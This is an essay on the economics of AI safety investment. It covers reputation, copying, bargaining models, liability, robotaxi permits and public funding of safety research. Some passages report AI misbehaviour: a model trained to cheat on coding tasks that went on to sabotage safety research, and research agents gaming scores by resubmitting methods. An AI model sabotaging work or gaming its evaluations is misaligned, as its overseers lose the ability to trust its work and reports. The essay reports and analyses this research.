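But buyers of AI are much better informed than buyers of used cars. They can try a model for a month, test it on their own work and look up public scores. These methods are good at finding common faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose one coding agent does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks and another does so once in 1,000. A company that tries each agent on 300 tasks has about a 72% chance of seeing nothing destructive from either, so it will probably choose the cheaper or faster one.

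Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can refuse to buy from the company again. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that this threat is enough to keep a company honest only if the company expects to lose more in future profits than it would gain by selling poor quality once at the price of good quality.

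For example, suppose customers' trust lets a developer earn $100 million a year more than it needs to stay in business. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that extra profit is worth $1 billion. If every customer would notice a drop in quality and leave, lowering quality would have to earn the developer an extra $1 billion in a single year to be worthwhile. If only one customer in ten would find out, an extra $100 million would be enough.

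Klein and Leffler assume that customers know who made the product and tell each other immediately when it disappoints. Both assumptions are often false for AI. A traveller who gets bad advice from an airline's chatbot may not know which developer's model it runs on, and customers may take years to notice a rare fault.

Competition can also weaken a developer's incentive to protect its reputation. If rivals push prices down until the developer earns only enough to stay in business, it has no extra profit to lose when its reputation suffers. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers have to pay somewhat more than the competitive price for sellers to find good quality worthwhile. Expected future profits also count, so AI developers don't need to be very profitable yet. But a developer that is short of money and doubts it will survive has much less reason to protect its reputation.

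### Findings that rivals copy

Some safety research produces knowledge that any developer can use. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would save each of five developers $4 million. The total savings would be $20 million, but a developer that funded the project alone would lose $6 million. The research might also help that developer attract customers from rivals, but this advantage would disappear once the rivals adopted the finding.

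How much this matters depends on how easy the finding is to copy. A rival could try inoculation prompting with very little work once Anthropic had published it, because it only changes some of the training instructions. RLHF took more work to reproduce, but the leading developers all adopted it.

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its findings secret. It can also benefit from a head start, because rivals need time to reproduce a result and may lack the data or staff to do it well. Secrecy makes the research more profitable but less useful to society, since other developers have to repeat the work or release less safe models. Developers still publish a lot of safety research, perhaps because it attracts staff and impresses regulators, or because they want their rivals' models to be safer too.

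Copying also reduces the return on capability research, so it gives developers a reason to favour capability over safety only if safety findings are copied more quickly or completely. That seems likely where developers publish their safety methods and keep their capability methods secret. Otherwise, copying is a reason to do less research of every kind.

### Gains that customers keep

When an AI model becomes more reliable, the businesses that build it into their products save money, and the developer has to bargain with them for a share of the savings. Tsoy's travel-agency model shows how this bargaining affects spending on safety.

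The developer, or provider, sells one AI model to several competing firms. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data n to train on.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over a fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much extra safety data k to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

The provider's data helps every firm, but it fits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data. A firm's total safety data is therefore k + n^ρ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.5, for example, 25 units from the provider are worth as much to a firm as 5 units of its own. The firm's cost for each item it sells is

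a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and the second part is the accident cost that more data can remove.

The provider and the firm bargain over how to split what the firm gains from using the model instead of working without it. The provider's share, φ, measures its bargaining power. The provider has already paid for its safety data by then, so it can't threaten to cut back on that data if the firm refuses to pay more.

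#### Why competing firms may spend more than suits them

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agency counts this business as a gain, although it is only a transfer within the industry.

The size of the effect depends on how similar the firms' products are, measured by γ from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With two firms, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the formulas imply that each firm aims for about 21% more safety data than would maximize the industry's profits.

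Customers also benefit from the firms' lower costs, and once the model includes that benefit, the best level of spending for society is about 20% above what the two firms choose. With five firms and γ = 0.7, competition pushes spending above that level. Neither comparison includes the direct harm that accidents do to customers, which Tsoy handles separately. Including that harm usually strengthens the case for safety spending, but not always, because lower costs also lead firms to sell more, which can mean more accidents.

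#### Why the provider may spend less

The provider can end up doing too little for the industry because it pays for all of its safety data and collects only part of the savings. If each firm pays a flat subscription and still buys some data of its own, the provider chooses

n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where m is the number of firms, λ is the price of a unit of the firms' data and λ_p is the price of a unit of the provider's. The level that would maximise the industry's profit comes from the same formula without φ.

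In an example with two firms, φ and ρ are both 0.5, a unit of the provider's data costs 1, and a unit of each firm's own data costs 10. The provider chooses (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10)² = 25 units, while the best level for the industry is (2 × 0.5 × 10)² = 100 units. The table compares these two levels when each firm wants a total equivalent to 12 units of its own data.

| | Provider chooses 25 | Provider chooses 100 |
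|---|---|---|
| What the provider's data is worth to each firm | 5 units | 10 units |
| Data each firm buys itself | 7 units | 2 units |
| Each firm's total safety data | 12 units | 12 units |
| Provider's spending | 25 | 100 |
| Both firms' spending | 140 | 40 |
| Total spending | 165 | 140 |

Going from 25 units to 100 costs the provider an extra 75 and saves the firms 100. The provider has half of the bargaining power, so it collects only 50 of that through higher fees and would lose 25 overall. (The provider's figures include one unit that the model starts with for free, which doesn't affect the difference between the columns.)

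The firms would gain by paying the provider 75 or slightly more for the extra data. But each firm negotiates alone, after the provider has made its choice, so they don't make this payment. A joint contract signed in advance could solve the problem. So could a law requiring the provider to supply 100 units, which would leave the provider 25 worse off and the firms 50 better off. Tsoy also considers subsidies, which raise the separate question of when public money is justified.

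Greater bargaining power reduces the gap. With φ = 0.8, the provider would choose 64 units. Charging by the amount of text makes firms use the model less, so with γ = 0.5, the provider would choose about 22 units under that kind of fee instead of 25.

In this example, the provider's low spending wastes money but causes no extra accidents, because the firms make up the difference with their own more expensive data. The low spending reduces safety when the firms buy no data themselves, which is probably normal for a small business using a ready-made chatbot. With two such firms and the same φ, ρ, β and γ as before, the provider chooses about 72% of the level that is best for the industry, and avoidable accident costs are about 8% higher. With ten firms selling very similar products, the provider may instead exceed the level that is best for the industry.

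Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. Tsoy doesn't test the results against real fees or safety budgets, so they show how under-investment could happen but not how large it is.

The firms would also keep part of the gain if a model became faster or smarter. So this problem, like copying, can explain why developers invest too little in improving their models, but not by itself why they would choose capability over reliability.

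### Whether buyers choose suppliers for safety

How well reputation works depends on whether buyers consider safety when choosing a supplier. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers who influence business decisions. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy and quality very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform. The figure was 75% for security and privacy, 73% for legal and compliance requirements, and only 52% for total cost.

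Buyers' past decisions are better evidence than their stated priorities. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI arrangements in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason and 48% gave security, privacy or control of their data, while only 22% gave lower cost. Buyers can also punish a supplier, since about half of the largest companies approve several tools for different needs and 36% said they might replace a main platform within a year.

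This survey is fairly good evidence that large businesses reward reliability, or at least suppliers they believe to be reliable. It is much weaker evidence that they reward safety for anyone else. Security in the survey means protecting the buyer's own data, and none of the factors Morning Consult names is harm to people outside the company. The closest is compliance, which protects outsiders only where the law already protects them.

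Anthropic has built its brand on safety more than any other developer, but at the largest companies, 20% of managers said their organisation had approved or used its Claude models, compared with 73% for Microsoft's Copilot. This shows that a reputation for safety can matter less than convenience. It doesn't show that buyers ignore safety, because many of these companies already bought other software from Microsoft.

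On the other side, VentureBeat reports that the software company GitLab praised Claude for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". Customer praise in the trade press is weak evidence, partly because the coverage leaves out companies that chose a rival. The praise also fits what the survey suggests, since a distracting or deceptive assistant is a nuisance to its own user.

### What Anthropic lost and gained in its Pentagon dispute

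The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that OpenAI took over the Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million.

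The contract itself was a small loss, since government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue (Mint, *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*). The larger threat was Hegseth's demand that every company doing business with the military cut its commercial ties with Anthropic. One expert told Bloomberg Government that this would be "a death blow" (*Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*). In March, Anthropic's finance chief said in a court filing that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Anthropic's lawyer gave the court a wider range, starting at hundreds of millions (S&P Global). Anthropic was asking for urgent relief at the time, so it had reason to emphasise the damage.

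Consumers initially sided with Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after Anthropic lost its contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), though 9to5Mac notes that Claude held the top position only briefly. Within days, the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT had reportedly risen by 295%. Anthropic said its paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

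Much of that growth may have had other causes. Anthropic told EMARKETER that Claude ranked 42nd on 8 February and then stayed in the top ten nearly every day, so most of the climb came before the blacklisting (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*). TechSpot points out that Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl advertisement mocking OpenAI. The dispute probably brought in some new customers, but the figures don't show how many stayed.

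Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of serious damage. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second. Revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months. (The earlier estimates of the cost of a six-week delay assumed revenue of $4.5 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, they would be about 15 times larger.) But demand for AI was growing so fast that Anthropic could have lost billions in sales and still reported figures like these.

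A federal judge blocked the government's actions in late March and ruled in August that they were unlawful. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had no basis in law, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Because the courts intervened, Anthropic's growth shows only that it could afford to lose one customer over a safety restriction, not that it could have afforded a boycott by all of that customer's suppliers.

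Anthropic's win was only partial. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate supply-chain label, which lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing work the contract allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon saw a safety restriction as a reliability problem, because Claude might not work when it was needed.

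The dispute is therefore a limited test of whether reputation rewards reliability. It concerned restrictions on use, which any customer could read about in the news, and consumers could switch apps in a minute. A developer that quietly spends more on preventing rare failures gets no such publicity.

### Liability and permits

Where buyers don't reward safety, courts and regulators can make accidents expensive. Driverless taxis are a useful test of this because their operators need permits in California and can't easily hide a crash on a public street.

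On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless rides nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

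The direct legal costs were tiny by comparison. State and federal fines came to about $2.1 million and were for how the company had reported the incident, not for the injury. Press reports put the settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million. Losing permission to operate was a far greater threat. A company that expected only the fines and settlement would have had little reason to spend much on preventing such an accident.

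The suspension was probably only one cause of Cruise's end. The business was already losing billions of dollars, and General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise's lack of openness also made its position worse, because a regulator that has to rely on a company's account of an accident has good reason to punish a misleading one severely.

Alphabet's Waymo, by contrast, says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The figure comes from the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By November Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, which it could not have done without permits.

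On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite the company's good record. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

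California restricted only the part of the service where the faults had appeared, and Waymo kept running on city streets. This kind of penalty gives a company a strong reason to fix a specific fault without destroying the rest of its business. It also rewards reliability where customers might not, because a passenger choosing a taxi is unlikely to know how it behaves at a freeway closure. Two companies are too few to prove that permits make robotaxis safer, particularly as they differed in funding and technology, but their cases suggest that the threat of losing a market is a much stronger incentive than ordinary fines.

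The same pressure would be harder to apply to developers of language models. A robotaxi company usually builds the driving system and operates the cars, so the public knows whom to blame. When a business builds a chatbot on another company's model, either could be at fault. Tsoy finds that moving part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability can increase spending on safety if more data would prevent most of the accidents it covers. If data can't prevent them, the added cost mainly shrinks the business, which leaves less reason to invest in safety.

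Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion caused $2 trillion of harm, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, and suspending its permit afterwards wouldn't help them. For harm on that scale, a regulator would have to demand evidence of safety before release and judge that evidence without a crash record like Waymo's.

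## When outside money for safety research is justified

Developers neglect some safety research because most of the benefit goes to outsiders, rivals or customers, and governments and philanthropists can pay for that research instead. But evidence that developers do too little research overall doesn't show that a particular grant will add anything. Developers usually start with the safety projects that bring in the most money, so a funder who picks the most promising project may be paying for work that a developer was about to do.

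### What developers would do anyway

Suppose a $10 million grant pays for research that will prevent $30 million of harm to outsiders. If p is the chance that developers would have done the same research without the grant, the grant adds an expected benefit of (1 − p) × $30 million.

| Chance that developers would do it anyway | Benefit the grant adds | Benefit minus the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6 million | −$4 million |
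| 10% | $27 million | $17 million |

The grant is worth making if the chance that developers would pay for the research themselves is below two thirds. If the chance is 80%, the grant would probably save developers $10 million they would otherwise have spent, and a foundation that wants to prevent harm has no reason to give that money to their shareholders.

Without a grant, developers may also do the research later or keep the results secret. Suppose the research prevents $3 million of harm a year for ten years. If developers would certainly have finished it two years later without the grant, the grant adds two years of benefit, or $6 million. If instead one of five equally large developers would have done the research immediately and kept it secret, it would have prevented only a fifth of the harm, so publishing the result adds $24 million. A funder can therefore prevent much more harm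 by insisting on publication, even in an area where companies are active.

Independent testing is another exception. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that developers have good reasons to test their own models, but also a reason to make the tests easy to pass. Outside testers paid by developers have a similar incentive, because a developer can hire someone more lenient next time. Delaney and colleagues conclude that governments and philanthropists might do well to support safety evaluations no matter how much companies spend on them.

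### Which research companies neglected

A study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was mainly meant to help funders estimate what safety research companies would do anyway. The researchers collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best. They then considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful, to predict where companies would do more.

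| Area | Share of papers (%) | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 39 | Stays high |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) | 24 | Stays high |
| Robustness | 13 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 11 | Stays high |
| Power-seeking | 4 | Rises somewhat |
| Honesty | 4 | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design | 3 | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 3 | Rises somewhat |
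| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Stays low |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Rises somewhat |

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect three areas, each for a different reason. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Publishing such work could alarm the public, invite regulation and give lawyers evidence that the company knew about a danger. Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, where it may be hard to tell which developer is to blame. Safety by design looks for new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do. This research could take many years and seemed unlikely to improve current products.

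The forecast for model organisms has held up poorly, at least for Anthropic. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company taught a model to cheat on coding tasks and found that it also began to sabotage safety research. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach and might continue regardless of the company's incentives. But they missed a commercial incentive, because they expected findings from simple models to be of little help in making products more useful. MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and a company that relies on such training needs to know whether it is teaching its models to sabotage work.

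Multi-agent safety has probably become less neglected too. Customers now give long jobs to teams of agents, so developers have more reason to find out why the teams fail, as Delaney and colleagues expected. Srinivasan and colleagues' 2026 experiments with teams of Claude agents show that the subject is attracting serious work, but they don't show how much of it developers are paying for. It is still difficult to assign blame when agents from different companies interact.

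The prediction about safety by design looks better. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026) was still calling on the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems for safety-critical uses. The institute favours neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. By 2024 the British government's research agency ARIA had committed £59 million to AI with mathematical safety guarantees. A research institute would have less reason to ask for that much public money if companies were doing a lot in this area, though neither example shows that they do nothing.

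Some of the predicted increases have also happened. OpenAI researchers have studied why models invent facts, and the company monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour by the model itself, which is a form of control. A new count of papers would be a much better test than these examples, but it would still miss unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues considered such work especially likely in robustness, because publishing a defence can help attackers. A funder who used the 2024 list today without checking it could easily pay for model organisms research that Anthropic would do anyway.

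### How much a programme has to achieve

It is harder to decide how much to spend in total, because nobody knows how large the risks are. Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem by estimating how much a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost. In October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on when the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks would justify the costs. The discussion site Society Speaks (2026) describes another study, apparently also by RAND, that applies break-even analysis to a major national investment in trustworthy AI research under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

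The basic calculation is the programme's cost divided by the loss it is meant to prevent. The table applies this to a $1.5 billion programme, the size of the New Lines Institute's, without accounting for the delay before any benefit arrives.

| Loss if the accident happens | Reduction in its chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 1.5 points |
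| $1 trillion | 0.15 points |

If developers had a 50% chance of doing the same research anyway, each figure in the second column would double.

Preventing smaller accidents can justify the spending too, if there are enough of them. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) refers to plausible accidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, and argues that frequent ones could consume much of AI's economic benefit. If each accident cost $1 billion, the programme would have to prevent an average of 1.5 to justify its cost.

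The method gives a threshold rather than a budget. Somebody still has to judge whether research can lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1.5 percentage points, and reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten. The threshold does help identify poor investments in extreme cases, such as a programme that would have to lower the chance by 15 points when the whole risk is only 5%.

### Jones's estimate

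The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate the best budget directly. In his model, society chooses each year between consuming its income and spending some of it to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. His baseline makes five main assumptions:

- If nobody spends anything on prevention, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which happens ten years from now or not at all.
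- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth about $10 million, the figure American government agencies use.
- Future generations count for nothing.

If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk in the baseline is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s)

Jones finds that the best budget, s, is 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the assumptions are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values, such as an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Giving some weight to future generations raised the average to 18.4%. In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States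 should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

These budgets look much too large for the assumptions behind them. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula appears to count only one year of spending when the programme lasts ten, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats the whole ten-year period as one unit of income.

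With that corrected, each of Jones's ten-year results applies to a risk ten times as high as the one he gives. The 15.8% budget would be right for an initial risk of 10%, and his 8.3% budget for a 0.5% risk would be right for a 5% risk. At his baseline risk of 1%, the best budget would be zero, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending would become worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4%.

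Jones's conclusion may still be right for people who think the danger is large. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who expected that much risk in the next ten years would arrive at budgets like his. But the survey's questions covered a much longer period, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at predicting extinction.

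His model is also of little help in valuing the next billion dollars, which is closer to the choice funders face. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. Under Jones's baseline assumptions it would lower the chance by about one in 9 million, so to break even it would have to be two to three times as effective as he assumes. That seems quite likely for the first billion, because a small field should still have cheap and useful projects to fund. Counting lives outside the United States would make the case stronger. The correction therefore weakens the argument for a much larger safety budget than today's far less than it weakens the argument for spending a tenth of the economy.

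### What governments spend

CAISSI, the US government's centre for testing AI safety, receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which must therefore be around $80 million. Jones's minimum of $310 billion is 31,000 times the American centre's budget, and the New Lines Institute's proposal, averaging $300 million a year, is 30 times that budget.

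These two offices' budgets leave out philanthropic grants, research that other agencies fund, and the companies' own work. The companies probably spend considerably more. In November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from capability research to safety and security. If each costs $1 million a year, this group alone costs ten times the American centre's budget.

CAISSI has problems besides funding. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring it more funding, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. But a larger budget would help AI buyers,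 and developers hoping to learn from each other's mistakes, much less if the centre didn't share its results.

### Whether AI can do the research cheaply

The right budget also depends on what research costs, and some of it is now very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, hallucination, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, Chen through its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

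Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They first surveyed the existing research. Each agent then repeated a cycle of proposing a training method, writing a short paper describing it, training the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sharing the result with the other agents. A separate AI model checked the code before training and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

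Chen and colleagues scored each test by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed. They then combined the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean. For example, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 90% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.9) = 60%. A method that closed 90% on one and nothing on the other would score zero, so agents couldn't succeed by fixing the fault in only one setting. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

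The agents made progress on all ten faults. For every fault, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

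An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. But the comparison is biased towards the agents, because only they could improve their methods after seeing the scores. Each agent result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. It is much stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply through many possible fixes than that their ideas are better than people's.

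A smaller experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered just those faults, so the result doesn't mean that the rest of Anthropic's alignment work was unnecessary.

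#### Problems without a score

The agents need a score to improve, so they can't do much about a fault that nobody knows how to measure. Studying a fault that appears only after days of work is also slow, because each attempt takes days rather than half an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Research without a reliable score also risks what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls undetected systematic errors. Agents might produce a convincing argument that the next, more powerful model is safe, with a mistake that neither they nor the people checking it can see. The developer would then release the model with unjustified confidence. This could happen even if the agents were honestly trying to help. Agents that try to cheat increase the risk.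 Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, and most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Cheap automated research shifts the need for outside money towards problems that are hard to measure. Developers are now more likely to fix measurable faults without a grant because they can afford to. Outside money seems more useful for designing measurements, running long experiments, and paying people who can check arguments that can't be scored.

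A grant for very inexpensive research can be worthwhile even if developers would probably have done the work. A $100,000 project that prevents $30 million of harm breaks even if there is a 1 in 300 chance that nobody else would have done it. Outside money can also be justified when a developer knows how to fix a fault but would rather keep it. Agents can find a cheap way to reduce sycophancy, for example, but they can't make a company use it if its users enjoy flattery.

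### Objections to outside funding

Public money may replace company money. If a $10 million grant leads developers to cut their own spending on the same problem by $6 million, it adds only $4 million of research, so each extra dollar of research costs the funder $2.50. The developers may also spend the savings on making models more capable, which could increase the danger.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for federal money for AI safety, replies that public funding of medical research by the National Institutes of Health increased biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because public medical research often produces discoveries that companies must then spend money to turn into drugs. A finished method for making a chatbot more accurate leaves a developer much less to do, so it is more likely to replace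 the company's own work. That risk is smaller for basic research, or for work that companies have already had a chance to do and declined.

Another objection is that making AI more reliable could lead people to use it more, and in more dangerous places. If research halves accidents per task but the number of tasks triples, accidents rise by 50%. Delaney and colleagues expect robustness research to be valuable to companies mainly because it lets them sell AI for higher-stakes uses. Research on control could have a similar effect by letting developers deploy models they know are misaligned.

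The Federation of American Scientists, which also wants public money for this research, regards wider use as a benefit because unreliability holds back useful applications. If each task brings enough benefit, society can gain even if wider use raises the total number of accidents. This argument works best for ordinary accidents that mostly harm users, and is much weaker for catastrophes or harm to people who get nothing from the product. A funder worried about those cases could favour research that detects dangerous models over research that makes all models easier to sell.

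Finally, the least careful developers may ignore any finding that is expensive to use. Suppose the developers who adopt a new safeguard are responsible for 40% of the harm it could prevent. The grant that added $27 million in the earlier example would add only $10.8 million, barely more than it cost. The careful developers would also have higher costs and could lose customers to their rivals.

One option is for outside funders to pay for research that makes safeguards cheaper. Anthropic's cheaper misuse filters, for example, gave less careful developers one less excuse for not using filters. But even a free safeguard can drive customers away if it blocks things they want. In such cases, research funding probably has to come with a rule that applies to all developers.

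### Grants, subsidies, prizes and required testing

A grant is the simplest way to pay for research that no company wants to do, because the researchers get their money before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. The funder bears the loss if the work fails. The funder also has to choose the projects, which is difficult if the people who understand them best are the applicants.

A subsidy usually costs less than a full grant when a company already has some reason to do the work. In the example that introduced the three tests, covering the developer's $5 million shortfall cost about half as much as a full grant. But only the developer knows the size of the shortfall, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. A general subsidy, such as a tax credit for all safety research, would pay companies for projects they would have done anyway, and might encourage them to relabel ordinary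 product work as safety research.

With a prize, the funder pays only for success and doesn't have to choose the researchers in advance. A Google DeepMind competition to find ways of making models forget information drew entries from more than a thousand teams, according to Delaney and colleagues. Prizes need a clear test of success, so they suit the same measurable problems that AI agents can now work on cheaply. Organisers would have to keep some of the tests secret, as Chen and colleagues did, or entrants could win by training on the questions. Prizes are poorly suited to a ten-year theoretical project, because few researchers can work that long without pay.

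Required testing makes careless developers do what careful ones already do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* argues that voluntary commitments are a start but real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. Required testing also costs the government relatively little, because companies pay most of the cost of meeting the standard. But a rule can only require tests that exist, and a poor test encourages companies to pass it without becoming safer. Grants for better tests and a requirement to use them therefore work better together than either alone.

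In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a policy that would redirect AI companies' own spending. The government would first define the point at which AI that automates AI research becomes seriously dangerous. Companies that reached that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues want any such policy to avoid disadvantaging careful developers, which is easier if the incentives apply to every company that reaches the threshold. They also want it to cost little if the danger never appears.

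Jones suggested to Gilson that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, could pay for safety research. Every developer that buys chips would pay it, including those that do no safety work, so it would fall less heavily on careful companies than voluntary contributions would. A simple version would also tax the chips that researchers use for safety experiments, so lawmakers might want to refund the tax on those chips.
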